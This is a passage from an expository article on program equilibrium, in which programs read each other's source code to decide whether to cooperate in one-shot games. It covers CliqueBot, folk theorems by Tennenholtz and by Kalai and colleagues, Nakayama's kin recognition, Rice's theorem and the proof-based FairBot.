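    if opponent_code == X: return D
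    else: return C
```

Y contains the text of X as stored data. It doesn't use its own text, so it doesn't have to be a quine. X gets at most 1 against Y, while any other program that defects against Y gets 3.

If X is CliqueBot, CliqueBot gets 1 against Y and DefectBot gets 3, so CliqueBot no longer weakly dominates DefectBot, as it did among Nakayama's three programs. Even a copy of CliqueBot with one extra space in its code would get 3 against Y. If X is DefectBot, DefectBot gets 1 against Y, while a program that always defects but has different code gets 3.

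There seems to be little reason to submit Y, since every program except X can exploit it. Barasz and colleagues discuss another contrived opponent, TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. They don't expect such programs to arise naturally but have no formal principle that excludes them.

Howard gives a less contrived example of an opponent against which CliqueBot does poorly. Suppose some programs run on a faster computer, so they can always work out what a slower opponent will do, and they then make the same move. Cooperating with such a program earns 2 and defecting earns 1. A slow CliqueBot defects because the fast program isn't a copy of itself, so it gets 1, while CooperateBot gets 2. An author who knew about the fast program would write one that stores its text, cooperates with it and with copies of itself, and defects against everyone else.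 But programs on an even faster computer could predict the fast program's move, and Howard concludes that there is no "godlike program superior to all others".

A program's rank in a tournament depends on which other programs enter. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament held for the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's book, a team from the University of Southampton submitted more than half of the 223 entries and won. Most team entries of this kind recognize a chosen "master" program by its opening moves and then let it exploit them.

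Programs that read code could do this in a single round. A master and four helpers could replace Howard's five DefectBots. The helpers cooperate with the master and each other but defect against CliqueBots, and the master defects against everyone. The master scores 17, each CliqueBot 13 and each helper 11. The master wins the tournament, but its team averages only 12.2. If higher-scoring programs became more common from one generation to the next, the helpers would become rarer, and the master would lose the opponents that gave it the lead.

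## Using the same construction in other games

CliqueBot cooperates if its opponent's code matches its own and defects otherwise. In another game, a program could respond to a match with any agreed move, even a random one, and otherwise make the move that hurts the opponent most. Tennenholtz worked out which payoffs programs can sustain this way, which depends on how severely the players can punish each other.

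### The minimax payoff and the folk theorem

A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the other players can force on that player, assuming the player responds as well as possible. Column has a best possible payoff against each thing Row could do, and Column's minimax payoff is the smallest of these. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, Column can get at most 3 if Row cooperates and at most 1 if Row defects, so Column's minimax payoff is 1. Row's is also 1.

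The harshest punishment is sometimes a random one. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes a game between a trendsetter and a copier, who each choose style A, choose style B, or give up. If neither gives up, the copier gets 3 when the styles match and 1 when they differ. If the trendsetter always chooses A, the copier can choose A too and get 3. If the trendsetter chooses between the styles by coin flip, the copier averages 2 with either style, which is the copier's minimax payoff.

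For two players, Tennenholtz's theorem says that a pair of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions:

- It is feasible, meaning that the players can get these payoffs on average with some pair of moves, which may be random as long as each player's draw is independent of the other's.
- It is individually rational, meaning that neither player gets less than the minimax payoff.

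Results of this kind are called folk theorems, after a similar result about repeated games that game theorists knew before anyone published it. Players of a repeated game have to wait for a later round to punish a defection, but a program can punish one even in a game with a single round.

The second condition is necessary because a player can always submit a program that ignores the opponent's code. In a two-player game, by von Neumann's minimax theorem, one such program, which may choose its move at random, guarantees the player at least the minimax payoff. A player who was getting less would switch to it. To show that the two conditions are also sufficient, Tennenholtz constructs a program for every pair of payoffs that meets them.

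### One text for two roles

Suppose the players agree that Row will always cooperate and Column will cooperate with probability 3/4. Row then gets 2 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. Column gets 2 with probability 3/4 and 3 otherwise, for an average of 2.25. Both averages are above the minimax payoff of 1, so some program equilibrium produces them.

The two players have to behave differently, but a program that looks for an exact copy of itself needs both to submit the same text. Tennenholtz's solution is to have the computer tell each program which player it represents, through a term called MYINDEX. In simplified form:

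```
AgreedProgram(opponent_code, my_role):
    if opponent_code != my_code: return D
    if my_role == "Row": return C
    else: return C with probability 3/4, otherwise D
```

If both players submit this text, both copies pass the test in the first line. Row's copy then returns C, and Column's copy makes the random choice in the last line. If either player submits anything else, the other player's copy returns D, and the player who switched gets at most 1, instead of 1.5 for Row or 2.25 for Column. So neither player gains by changing programs.

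The computer has to supply each program's role. If Row's copy contained the word "Row" where Column's contained "Column", the texts would differ and both programs would defect. The players could instead submit two different programs that recognize each other, like Howard's P and Q.

In other games, the programmer replaces the D in the first line with whatever punishes the opponent most. This punishment may depend on the role. For the trendsetter, it is a coin flip between A and B. Tennenholtz's general program starts with a table listing each player's agreed move and each player's part in punishing every other player.

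### Enforcing a random move

Column would gain by defecting more often than the agreement allows. Row always cooperates after a match, so always defecting would give Column 3 instead of an average of 2.25. Row couldn't detect this from a single defection, because the agreed program also defects a quarter of the time. In a repeated game Row could count how often Column defects, but here there is only one round.

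Row's program can check the probability by reading Column's code, without seeing the outcome. If Column changes 3/4 to 1/2, the texts no longer match and Row's program defects, even if the altered program would have cooperated this time.

This works only if Column can't influence the draw. Tennenholtz's programs output probabilities, and he notes that something other than the computer running them may carry out the chosen moves. If Column made the draw in private, Column could defect and blame bad luck. The computer, or something else that both players trust, therefore has to make the draw.

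Computers also store probabilities with limited precision. Tennenholtz notes that a program can specify a probability to within 2⁻ᵏ using k binary digits. Two digits are enough to represent 3/4 exactly, but no finite number of digits can represent 1/3 exactly.

### Many equilibria, some of them unfair

Let Row cooperate with probability p and Column with probability q. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the averages are

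Row: 1 + 2q − p

Column: 1 + 2p − q

In other words, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. Both players average at least 1 as long as neither cooperates more than twice as often as the other. Every such pair of probabilities is the outcome of some program equilibrium, including all of these:

| Row cooperates | Column cooperates | Row's average | Column's average |
|---|---|---|---|
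| always | always | 2 | 2 |
| always | 3/4 of the time | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| always | 1/2 of the time | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1/2 of the time | 1/2 of the time | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| never | never | 1 | 1 |

In the third case, Column takes the entire gain from cooperation, and Row does no better than with DefectBot. The fourth case treats the players equally but leaves both worse off than if they always cooperated.

The theorem doesn't determine which of these programs the players will submit. If Row submits an ordinary CliqueBot and Column submits the program that gives Column 2.25, the texts differ and both players get 1. Both would rather submit matching programs than different ones, but they disagree about which program to use. So they still have to solve a bargaining problem before they submit anything.

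Kalai and colleagues compare the situation to a real estate office with a large, possibly infinite, stock of contracts. A buyer and a seller each sign one, and the sale goes through only if they sign the same one. The authors find it hard to imagine the two picking the same contract without talking, but think it fairly likely after a conversation, even a nonbinding one. They also suggest that whoever designs the available commitments could include only those that lead to efficient or fair outcomes.

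### Sharing a lottery

In some games, independent random moves waste much of what the players could gain. Kalai and colleagues give this example:

| | Column fights | Column relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| Row fights | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| Row relinquishes | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fighting is better for each player whatever the other does, and the minimax payoff is 2. The players' combined payoff is highest when exactly one of them fights. If they used a fair coin to decide who fights, each would average 5. Without a shared coin, if each independently fights with probability x, each averages 2x² + 10x(1 − x), or 10x − 8x². The maximum is 3.125, at x = 5/8, and this is the best equal outcome Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

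The players can make a shared coin flip out of two private ones. Each player adds a randomly chosen 0 or 1 to the agreed program text, and the comparison ignores this digit. If the rest of the text matches, Row fights when the digits are the same and Column fights when they differ. A player gains nothing by choosing the digit another way, because the other player's random digit already makes both results equally likely. The loser gets 0 and would rather fight and get 2, but the program has already been submitted. If the rest of the text doesn't match, the program fights, so a player who submits something else gets at most 2.

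Kalai and colleagues use numbers between 0 and 1 instead of digits, which lets the players share a lottery with any odds. For every finite two-player game, their theorem gives a single set of "commitment devices" whose equilibria produce every individually rational pair of payoffs, including those that require a shared lottery. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a shared lottery adds no new pairs of average payoffs, because the averages depend only on how often each player cooperates.

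A device can be a lawyer, an agent or a newspaper advertisement as well as a program, as long as it determines a move once the other player's device is known. Kalai and colleagues rule out commitments that respond to the other player's move. If two shops each promise to sell at $500 but undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. A promise that depends on the wording of the other shop's advertisement avoids this circularity, just as CliqueBot does by responding to code.

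Commitment must also be voluntary. Each player can choose a move in the original game directly, and the other player's device can't react to which move they chose. Cooperation therefore doesn't depend on forcing anyone to use a device.

Kalai and colleagues' devices can't randomize, which makes some punishments harder to carry out. The trendsetter has to flip a coin in advance and submit a device that punishes with the result, for example style A. If the copier's device could read that result, it would also choose A and get 3 instead of 2. Kalai and colleagues therefore exclude devices that react to this part of a submission. Tennenholtz's programs don't have this problem, because their code contains only the odds.

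### Harsher punishments and the cost of running time

A program that can run its opponent can punish more severely. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) lets players submit any program, including one that may never halt. When the texts don't match, the punishing program simulates the opponent to find its move, then picks the reply that is worst for the opponent. The trendsetter's program can compute which style the copier's program chooses and pick the other one, so the copier gets 1, which is less than the minimax payoff of 2. The copier can't prevent this by choosing at random, because the players' programs are deterministic.

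To deal with programs that run forever, Fortnow multiplies a program's payoff by δᵗ, where t is the number of steps it takes and δ is slightly less than 1. A program that never produces a move gets 0. Fortnow suggests thinking of δ as about 1 − 10⁻¹², in which case taking a million steps reduces the payoff by about a millionth. A punisher may get stuck simulating an opponent that never halts, but that opponent gets 0 too.

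Fortnow's theorem applies to two-player games with no negative payoffs in which each player can get more than their punishment level. That level is the payoff a player can guarantee by choosing a fixed move that the opponent sees before replying. For any outcome that gives each player at least their punishment level, including outcomes that need a shared lottery, some equilibrium has payoffs as close to it as desired, if δ is close enough to 1.

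The requirement that each player has something to gain matters because comparing code takes time. In one of Fortnow's examples, the first player can get 1 at once with a fixed move and can never get more, so it has no reason to run a longer program. As a result, some outcomes that the other theorems allow cannot be achieved. The delay also breaks a tie in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Against DefectBot, CliqueBot now earns very slightly less than a second DefectBot would, because it compares the texts before defecting.

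The method also works in a game with no ordinary equilibrium. Two players each name an integer, the higher number wins $100, and a tie splits the money. Whatever one player does, the other can improve by choosing a large enough number. Fortnow's programs name 1 if they recognize each other. Otherwise, each runs its opponent and adds one to the opponent's number. A player who submits a different program either never names a number or loses, so both players submit the agreed program and get just under $50.

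### Groups that change programs together

Tennenholtz's construction also works for more than two players, but each program then has to determine which player to punish. Cooper and colleagues use a game in which players 2 and 3 each either cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives only the defector 8. Player 1 can do nothing or transfer 3 from either of them to the other. If players 2 and 3 cooperate and player 1 does nothing, everyone gets 6.

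If player 2 submits a different program, player 1's program takes 3 from player 2 and player 3's program defects. Player 2 then gets at most 5, so player 2 gains nothing by switching. Code matching makes this easy because the programs can detect whose text has changed. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that simulate one another can't sustain every equilibrium in Tennenholtz's theorem unless they share a source of randomness.

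The equilibrium doesn't protect player 1 against players 2 and 3 acting together. Tennenholtz's program checks the players in order, so if players 2 and 3 both submit other programs, player 1's program detects player 2's first and takes 3 from player 2. But player 3 no longer has to help with the punishment. If player 2 defects and player 3 defects half the time, they average 6.5 and 8.5 respectively, while player 1 averages 1.5.

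In a strong equilibrium, no group of players can all gain by changing strategies together. Few games have one. *Strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) adds a mediator, a reliable party that offers to play on behalf of anyone who agrees and announces in advance how it will play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it could promise to cooperate for both players if both accept and to defect for a player who accepts alone. Accepting is then an equilibrium. It is also a strong one, because the two payoffs never add up to more than 4, so the players can't both get more than the 2 they each get from cooperating.

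Fortnow describes the mediator model as a generalization of program equilibrium. *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games* cites a theorem of Monderer and Tennenholtz that the best mediated equilibrium of any symmetric game achieves the best total outcome. Mediators can stabilize many games against groups that deviate together, but in the three-player game above they can't protect the outcome in which everyone gets 6. Player 1 can only move payoff between players 2 and 3, who get a total of 16 if both defect and 12 if both cooperate. Whatever the mediator has player 1 do in response, players 2 and 3 can leave together in a way that gives each of them more than 6.

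### Contracts that refer to one another

Pennsylvania exempts some workers who live in other states from its taxes if their home state has a "reciprocal" agreement. *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2012) studies how to write such agreements so that each can refer to the other without an endless regress. Each player submits a contract in a formal language that includes arithmetic. Since every text has a Gödel number, a contract can refer to another contract, or to itself, by number. If two states want different terms, each can write a contract that refers to the other's, as Howard's P and Q do.

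If all players know each other's payoffs, the result is again a folk theorem, for any number of players. In a 2009 version, Peters and Szentes prove that a combination of nonrandom moves is an equilibrium outcome if and only if each player gets at least their minimax payoff, calculated without random punishments. The shared lottery of Kalai and colleagues extends this to random outcomes. The contracts stay the same from game to game, whereas Tennenholtz writes a new program for each outcome.

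The language can also express conditions that no program could always check, such as "cooperate if the other contract has the same effect as this one, however it is written". This condition would remove CliqueBot's main weakness in theory, but the players or a court might be unable to work out what the contract requires. The contracts that Peters and Szentes use to prove the folk theorem don't need such conditions, and a computer could carry them out.

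The results change when players have private information, because a player's choice of contract can reveal it, which can be useful. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, two people must dig together to recover a treasure that is equally likely to be buried in any of three places. One person lives at the first place and the other at the second. Each knows whether the treasure is buried where they live, but they can't talk to each other. Without commitments, they find it at most two thirds of the time.

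Suppose each player instead chooses between two devices. A "stubborn" device stays home. A "flexible" one goes to its partner's home if the partner is stubborn, and to the third place if the partner is also flexible. If each player chooses the stubborn device exactly when the treasure is at their own home, they always meet where the treasure is.

These two people want the same thing, but when players' interests conflict, a player may not want to reveal private information through a contract, since the others can use it when they move. Peters and Szentes prove that with private information, such contracts can support fewer outcomes than a central organizer who designs the rules for everyone.

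## Accepting programs that are not exact copies

Two CliqueBots cooperate only if their texts are identical, and people who write the program separately will rarely produce identical texts. A few added spaces are enough to start a new clique. Howard remarks that such small differences divide groups in the real world too.

Barasz and colleagues treat programs as formulas of arithmetic that receive each other's Gödel numbers. There are many ways to number formulas, and two CliqueBots written for different numbering schemes would also defect against each other.

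If a program has ten places where an author may or may not put a space, it has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions. Two authors who make these choices at random have a 1 in 1,024 chance of submitting the same version. Their average payoff is about 1.001, barely more than the 1 that two DefectBots each get.

The programmers can avoid this by agreeing on a text beforehand, but then most of the coordination happens before the programs exchange any code. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) describe the exchange of source code as the limiting case of the information that real agents normally have about each other. CliqueBot receives its opponent's entire source code but uses it only to check whether the two programs are identical.

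### The cost of splitting into cliques

Suppose a large population consists of k equally large cliques, and each program plays a randomly chosen opponent. A program meets a member of its own clique with probability 1/k and gets R. Otherwise it gets P. Its average payoff is

R/k + P(1 − 1/k) = P + (R − P)/k.

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, programs split evenly into k cliques earn an average of 1 + 1/k per game against randomly drawn opponents. A single clique earns 2, two cliques earn 1.5, and ten cliques earn 1.1. Ten cliques get a tenth of what cooperation could add, even though every author had the same idea of cooperating only with exact copies. In a tournament of 100 programs where each plays every other once, ten cliques of ten score 108 points per program, compared with 198 for a single clique and 99 if all the programs were DefectBots.

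If the cliques have different sizes, the sum of the squares of their population shares replaces 1/k. The average payoff is 1.52 with one clique of 70% and three of 10% each, compared with 1.25 for four equal cliques. So a common standard helps even if some authors ignore it, and an author who can guess which version will be most common should submit that one.

Selection would eventually favor the largest clique, as in the replicator dynamics described earlier. But a single tournament has no generations over which programs could converge, and cliques of equal size wouldn't converge until chance made one larger. Barasz and colleagues compare such a population to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

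### Two programs that behave alike

An added space can have two quite different results, depending on whether the author also adds it to the stored text. Let K be a CliqueBot that works as a quine, K′ the version with the space in both places, and Z the version with the space only in the code. The table shows what the program on the left earns:

| | against K | against K′ | against Z |
|---|---|---|---|
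| K | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| K′ | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 1 |

K′ cooperates only with its own copies, so it and K defect against each other. Z does worse because its stored text still describes K, so it cooperates with K and defects against every other program, including its own copies. K defects against Z because Z's text contains an extra space, so K gets 3 and Z gets 0.

K and Z make the same move against every opponent, since each cooperates with K and defects against everything else. Barasz and colleagues call two programs "behaviorally equivalent" if, for every opponent, there is a proof that they make the same move. The proof must use the axioms of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A program is "behavioral" if it provably makes the same move against any two behaviorally equivalent opponents.

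CliqueBot is not behavioral, because K cooperates with K and defects against Z. Barasz and colleagues call a program a modal agent if its move depends only on what it can prove about the opponent's moves against it and against certain simpler programs. They prove that all modal agents are behavioral, so CliqueBot can't be one. FairBot is a modal agent that cooperates if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it, so it can cooperate with programs whose code is worded differently from its own.

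A program's behavior alone also doesn't determine whether it is unexploitable. K is unexploitable, but it exploits Z, which makes exactly the same moves.

### Exposing an exact matcher

An opponent doesn't need to understand a program's code to find out that it relies on exact matching. Call the program X. The opponent disguises X by writing a new program that contains a scrambled version of X's text, unscrambles it, and runs the result on the code of whatever program it is playing. The disguised program makes the same moves as X, but its text looks nothing like X's. The opponent makes two disguised copies with different scrambling and runs them against each other.

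If X is the CliqueBot K, each disguised copy rebuilds K's original text, finds that the other's text doesn't match it, and returns D. Two undisguised copies of K return C. Disguising a program doesn't change its moves, so the results differ because X responds to the opponent's wording. The tester's own program is not a copy of X, so it should expect X to defect, and its best move is to defect too.

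X could pass this test and still be a bad partner. It might recognize its copies by a more complicated method that still works when they are disguised, such as checking how the opponent responds to some unusual program. It might also cooperate with everyone except the tester. A program that receives its own source from outside could use a digital signature to detect changes to that text and cooperate whenever it finds any, so it would behave better in the test than in the game. If X simulates its opponents, the two disguised copies may simulate each other forever, so the tester also needs a time limit.

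### Ignoring the formatting

The simplest fix is to remove the formatting from both texts before comparing them, or to compare tokens, which has a similar effect. If the computer supplies each program's source, the 1,024 versions that differ only in their spaces all cooperate with one another. But the comparison may then ignore a difference that changes a program's move, as in the Python example with the indented line.

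Comparing tokens reverses the earlier advice about editing quines. The version with the space in both the code and the stored text still doesn't match the original, but the version with the space only in the code now does. Because its stored text still describes the original, this second version accepts both the original and its own copies.

The routine that removes formatting is part of the program. If two programmers write this routine differently, their programs still differ after the formatting is removed, so they defect against each other. Ignoring formatting makes each clique larger, but the programmers still have to agree on the rest of the program's text.

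### Lists of accepted programs

A builder can also write a program that stores the texts of several programs and cooperates with any opponent whose text is on the list. Barasz and colleagues mention this option, along with storing a pattern that describes the acceptable texts. They warn that the list should include only programs that would cooperate with the new version.

Suppose A and B are CliqueBots with different texts, and A's author adds B to a list of programs that A cooperates with. B still cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so the new A cooperates while B defects. The new A gets 0 against B, while the old A got 1. A list therefore can't get existing CliqueBots to cooperate with each other unless their authors change them too.

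The two authors can't solve the problem by storing each program's complete text in the other. A program that contains all of another program's text plus some instructions is longer than that program, and A and B can't each be longer than the other. At least one of them has to compute the other's text instead of storing it, as a quine computes its own.

A one-sided list works if the listed program doesn't rely on matching. Howard's fast program, for example, cooperates with any slower program that cooperates with it.

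Barasz and colleagues' main objection is that a list takes the set of cooperators as given, with all the reasoning about who belongs on it done outside the program. A new program that would return cooperation gets D until someone adds it to the list. Revising the list also changes the program's own text, which the other programs must then accept.

### Pairs and larger families

Howard's programs P and Q accept each other but not their own copies. They avoid the length problem because each rebuilds the other's text by changing the number at the top of a shared template.

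In a population made up only of P and Q, with shares p and q, P earns 1 + q on average and Q earns 1 + p, so the rarer program earns more. Selection therefore pushes them toward equal numbers, whereas with two ordinary cliques it would favor the larger one. At equal numbers, each program averages 1.5, the same as members of two equal-sized cliques.

The method extends to m programs that share a template, each accepting every number except its own. If they are equally common, each meets a copy of itself with probability 1/m, so the average payoff is 2 − 1/m. For ten such programs the average is 1.9, compared with 1.1 for ten cliques. If each program also accepts its own number, the average is 2.

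A programmer who wants as much cooperation as possible would therefore accept every number, or leave the number out of the comparison, as in the shared coin flip described earlier. This allows for planned differences, such as different roles in a game. It doesn't help two programmers who have never spoken, because they won't have used the same template.

### Matching only the part that plays the game

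Most of a large program may have nothing to do with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Howard suggests a program that identifies the subroutine its opponent uses to play this game and cooperates if that subroutine is identical to the one it uses itself. The rest of the two programs can differ. Keeping records of earlier games would make two CliqueBots stop matching, but these programs can keep such records as long as they don't use them when they play this game.

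Finding the right subroutine is harder than comparing it. Suppose the shared subroutine is called `play`, and someone submits this:

```
play(opponent_code):
    (the shared subroutine)

main(opponent_code):
    play(opponent_code)
    return D
```

The program contains and runs `play` but ignores the result. A matcher that only checks whether the subroutine appears in the program's text will cooperate and get 0.

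One solution is to put the shared part at the very beginning, where it runs first:

```
if opponent_code starts with OPENING: return C
otherwise run the rest of this program
```

Here `OPENING` stands for the complete text of the shared part, which the program rebuilds as a quine would. When two programs with this opening play each other, both return C before running the rest of their code, so neither can defect later.

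Later text must not be able to change what the opening does, so the opening can't rely on anything that the rest of the program can redefine. In an ordinary JavaScript script, the computer processes the named functions before it runs the first line, and if two have the same name, the later one replaces the earlier one. If the opening called a function to compare the texts, an author could keep the opening intact and redefine that function further down to make the program defect.

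The rest of the program also determines whether cooperation is an equilibrium. If Row's program defects against every program without the opening, Column gets at most 1 by leaving the opening out. If Row's program cooperates with every program instead, Column can submit DefectBot and get 3. Unlike an exact match with CliqueBot, a matching opening doesn't guarantee that the opponent defects against outsiders. But requiring only a matching opening lets an author use the rest of the program to defect against CooperateBot or to try a more sophisticated strategy on outsiders.

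### Are two identical programs one player?

Subroutine matching also lets Howard answer the objection that two players with the same program are really one individual. Programs that share only a subroutine can have different tasks, data and histories. Howard says they have the same "gene" for playing this game and compares them to twins, who are separate individuals despite their identical genes.

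Howard also points to P and Q, which recognize each other but not themselves, and argues that such programs need not be related. This reply is weaker for the version described above, in which P and Q differ by a single digit.

Two exact copies can't make different moves when they meet, because they run the same instructions on the same text. But the dilemma is between the two people who submitted them, and either could have submitted DefectBot instead.

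### Recognizing kin

Mikio Nakayama's solution, in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, is a program that recognizes a family of variants. The variants are built from a finite set of redundant instructions, which have no effect on the rest of a program. Suppose there are two of them, SKIP and WAIT. The descendants of a program are the program itself and every program made by adding these instructions at the end, in any order and any number. There are 2ⁿ descendants with n added instructions, and all descendants make the same moves as the original.

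Anyone can trace a program back to its ancestor by removing redundant instructions from the end until the last one remaining is not redundant. Two programs are kin if they have the same ancestor. In code, the kin-recognizing program looks like this:

```
KinBot(opponent_code):
    if ancestor(opponent_code) == ancestor(my_code): return C
    else: return D
```

Suppose one player submits KinBot with SKIP added at the end, and the other submits it with WAIT and SKIP added. Each program removes the additions, finds the same ancestor and returns C, so both players get 2. A quine's author doesn't have to copy the additions into the stored text, because the comparison is still correct if that text describes the ancestor.

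Kinship has three properties that make it suitable for mutual cooperation. Every program is kin to itself. If x is kin to y, then y is kin to x. If x is kin to y and y is kin to z, then x is kin to z, because a program has only one ultimate ancestor. Kinship therefore divides all programs into separate families.

In a later paper, Nakayama gives a more general version that doesn't specify how descendants arise. It requires three assumptions:

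1. An algorithm can decide whether one program is a descendant of another.
2. No descendant has a smaller index than its ancestor, where a program's index is the number that encodes its text.
3. If two programs have a descendant in common, one of them is a descendant of the other.

Two programs x and y are kin if both descend from some program w. By the second assumption, w can't have a larger index than either of them, so an algorithm that decides whether they are kin only has to try the indices from 0 up to the smaller of theirs. For each index, it checks whether x and y both descend from the program with that index, which the first assumption makes possible. The third assumption ensures that kin of kin are kin.

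Since an algorithm can always decide whether two programs are kin, Nakayama's existence proof for CliqueBot also works with "x and y are kin" in place of "x = y". The modified proof yields a program x that cooperates with its kin and defects against all other programs.

Any program y that is kin to x makes the same moves as x, because both behave like their common ancestor. So y cooperates with the kin of x, which are also its own kin. The whole family therefore consists of kin recognizers that cooperate with one another. If the set of redundant instructions is empty, each family has one member and the program is an ordinary CliqueBot.

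Any two members of the family form a program equilibrium. If a player submits an outsider instead, the other program plays D, so that player gets at most 1. Nakayama also proves that the family as a whole is evolutionarily stable. Unlike CliqueBot, a kin recognizer has variants that do just as well, so the mix within the family can drift. This drift is harmless because every member defects against outsiders.

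Suppose the ten cliques in the population belong to two families of five, and the programs within each family differ only in instructions added at the end. If every program recognized and cooperated with the others in its family, the average payoff would rise from 1.1 to 1.5. It would reach 2 only if every author started from the same original program.

### The program that sacrifices itself

A programmer can easily write a program outside the family by accident. Suppose someone adds SKIP to the beginning of KinBot instead of the end, without changing the stored text. Call the result z. It still rebuilds the original KinBot, so it cooperates with the whole family. But removing instructions from the end of z doesn't produce the original KinBot, so every member of the family defects against z.

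Nakayama calls such programs self-sacrificing. They cooperate with a particular family of programs, all of which exploit them. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, z gets 0 against each member, while the member gets 3. Since z isn't in the family itself, it doesn't cooperate with its own copies. Z, the CliqueBot with a space added only to its code, is also self-sacrificing, but its family has only one member.

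Nakayama describes z as highly altruistic and finds it surprising that such a program must exist whenever a kin recognizer does. The word "altruistic" fits the payoffs, but in this example z sacrifices itself because of an editing mistake. Self-sacrificing programs do badly under selection. They earn 0 against the family and 1 against each other, while family members earn 2 among themselves and 3 against the self-sacrificing programs. Nakayama takes this to explain why cooperation among relatives is more common than one-sided sacrifice.

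A builder can catch the mistake by running the program against an exact copy before submitting it. In that test, a correct kin recognizer returns C, while z returns D. If the computer supplied each program's own source, the misplaced SKIP would start a new family instead. Someone could still write z on purpose by storing the text of KinBot as data.

### Why no program can accept exactly its behavioral equals

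A program that cooperated with everything that behaves as it does would cooperate with z, with renamed and rearranged versions of itself, and with translations into other notations. But no such program exists, because of Rice's theorem. According to the theorem, if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property.

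The reason is that such an algorithm would also decide whether any given computation ever ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. Suppose X always halts and cooperates with exactly those programs that make the same moves as X. Now take any computation, called `task`, and write this opponent:

```
Y(opponent_code):
    run task
    return X(opponent_code)
```

If `task` ends, Y then makes the same moves as X, so X cooperates with Y. If `task` runs forever, Y never makes a move, so X defects. Anyone could then look at X's move against Y to find out whether `task` ends. Since no algorithm can determine this for every task, X can't exist.

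It doesn't help to admit only programs that always halt. Y can run `task` for a limited time that depends on the opponent:

```
Y(opponent_code):
    run task for as many steps as opponent_code has characters
    if task has ended: return the opposite of X(opponent_code)
    else: return X(opponent_code)
```

This version always halts. If `task` never ends, Y makes the same moves as X against everyone. If it ends after a million steps, Y makes a different move against every opponent with at least a million characters. X would again have to determine whether `task` ends.

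A tournament could limit both the length of programs and their running time. The number of possible opponents would then be finite, and a program could in principle compare two others by running each of them against every possible opponent. But even a limit of 1,000 bytes allows about 10²⁴⁰⁸ possible texts, far too many to test in practice.

Levine and Szentes (2006), in *Can A Turing Player Identify Itself?*, prove that no algorithm can decide for every pair of Turing machines whether the two are functionally equivalent. They argue that this matters for theories of repeated play and of evolution.

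Rice's theorem also implies that every kin recognizer has a self-sacrificing counterpart, however its author defines kinship. An algorithm can decide which programs belong to the family, but no algorithm can decide which programs make the same moves as its members, so the two sets differ. Since all members of the family make the same moves, some program outside the family must make those moves too. That program cooperates with the family, and the family defects against it. Nakayama attributes this altruism to the players' bounded rationality, since a perfect recognizer would accept every program that behaves as it does.

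Different families can't merge by recognizing each other as kin recognizers either. Nakayama considers a program that would cooperate with every kin recognizer, whatever its family, and shows that no algorithm can tell which programs are kin recognizers. The problem is harder than deciding whether a program halts. Running a program that halts eventually confirms that it does, but no procedure can provide such confirmation for every kin recognizer, or for every program that isn't one.

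No program can decide, for every possible opponent, whether that opponent will ever make a move. Nakayama concludes that the game needs an outside umpire. In practice, the time limits and default actions described earlier fill this role, because they assign an outcome without anyone having to predict whether a program would eventually stop.

Nakayama calls the kin recognizer one of the "logically maximal" extensions of CliqueBot. This is true only in a loose sense, because a builder can always add another redundant instruction to the set and get larger families. A program that uses the larger set has a different text, so old recognizers will treat it as a stranger unless it meets their definition of kin. If authors keep improving their definitions of kinship, their programs can therefore end up in separate cliques again.

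Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that gives the right answer for every opponent, but a program can still cooperate with the opponents it can verify and defect against the rest. KinBot accepts an opponent if the two have the same ancestor. This test is stricter than necessary, because KinBot's payoff depends only on the move the opponent makes against it, so an opponent that plays quite differently against other programs could still be a suitable partner.

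## Cooperating on proof that the opponent cooperates

Instead of comparing texts, a program can try to establish directly what move the opponent will make against it. FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues define, does this by looking for a mathematical proof:

```
FairBot(opponent_code):
    if there is a proof that opponent_code returns C against my_code: return C
    else: return D
```

FairBot rebuilds `my_code` as a quine, as CliqueBot does. It looks for proofs from the axioms of Peano arithmetic. Every program has a Gödel number and every step of a computation corresponds to a calculation, so "this program returns C when it reads that text" translates exactly into a statement about numbers. A proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a program can check it.

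FairBot is unexploitable if Peano arithmetic is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. FairBot cooperates only if there is a proof that the opponent cooperates with it, and soundness guarantees that the opponent then does. It cooperates with CooperateBot, for which the proof is short. It defects against DefectBot and CliqueBot because both defect against it, so there is no proof that they cooperate.

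FairBot would lose this protection if its proof system were unsound, even if the system contained no contradiction. Suppose FairBot used Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic contains a contradiction". Someone could submit a program that cooperates if and only if Peano arithmetic contains a contradiction. That program defects, but the false axiom gives an easy proof that it cooperates, so FairBot would cooperate and get 0.

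A computer couldn't run FairBot as defined here, because its search would never end if no proof existed. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues) treats such programs as consulting an oracle, an imaginary device that can always tell them whether a statement has a proof. This keeps the mathematics simple, and most of the reasoning also applies to programs that stop searching after a while.

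### Löb's theorem

When two FairBots meet, each cooperates if there is a proof that the other cooperates, and defects otherwise. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with this rule. A proof of cooperation would apparently have to show that one FairBot finds a proof that the other finds a proof, and so on forever.

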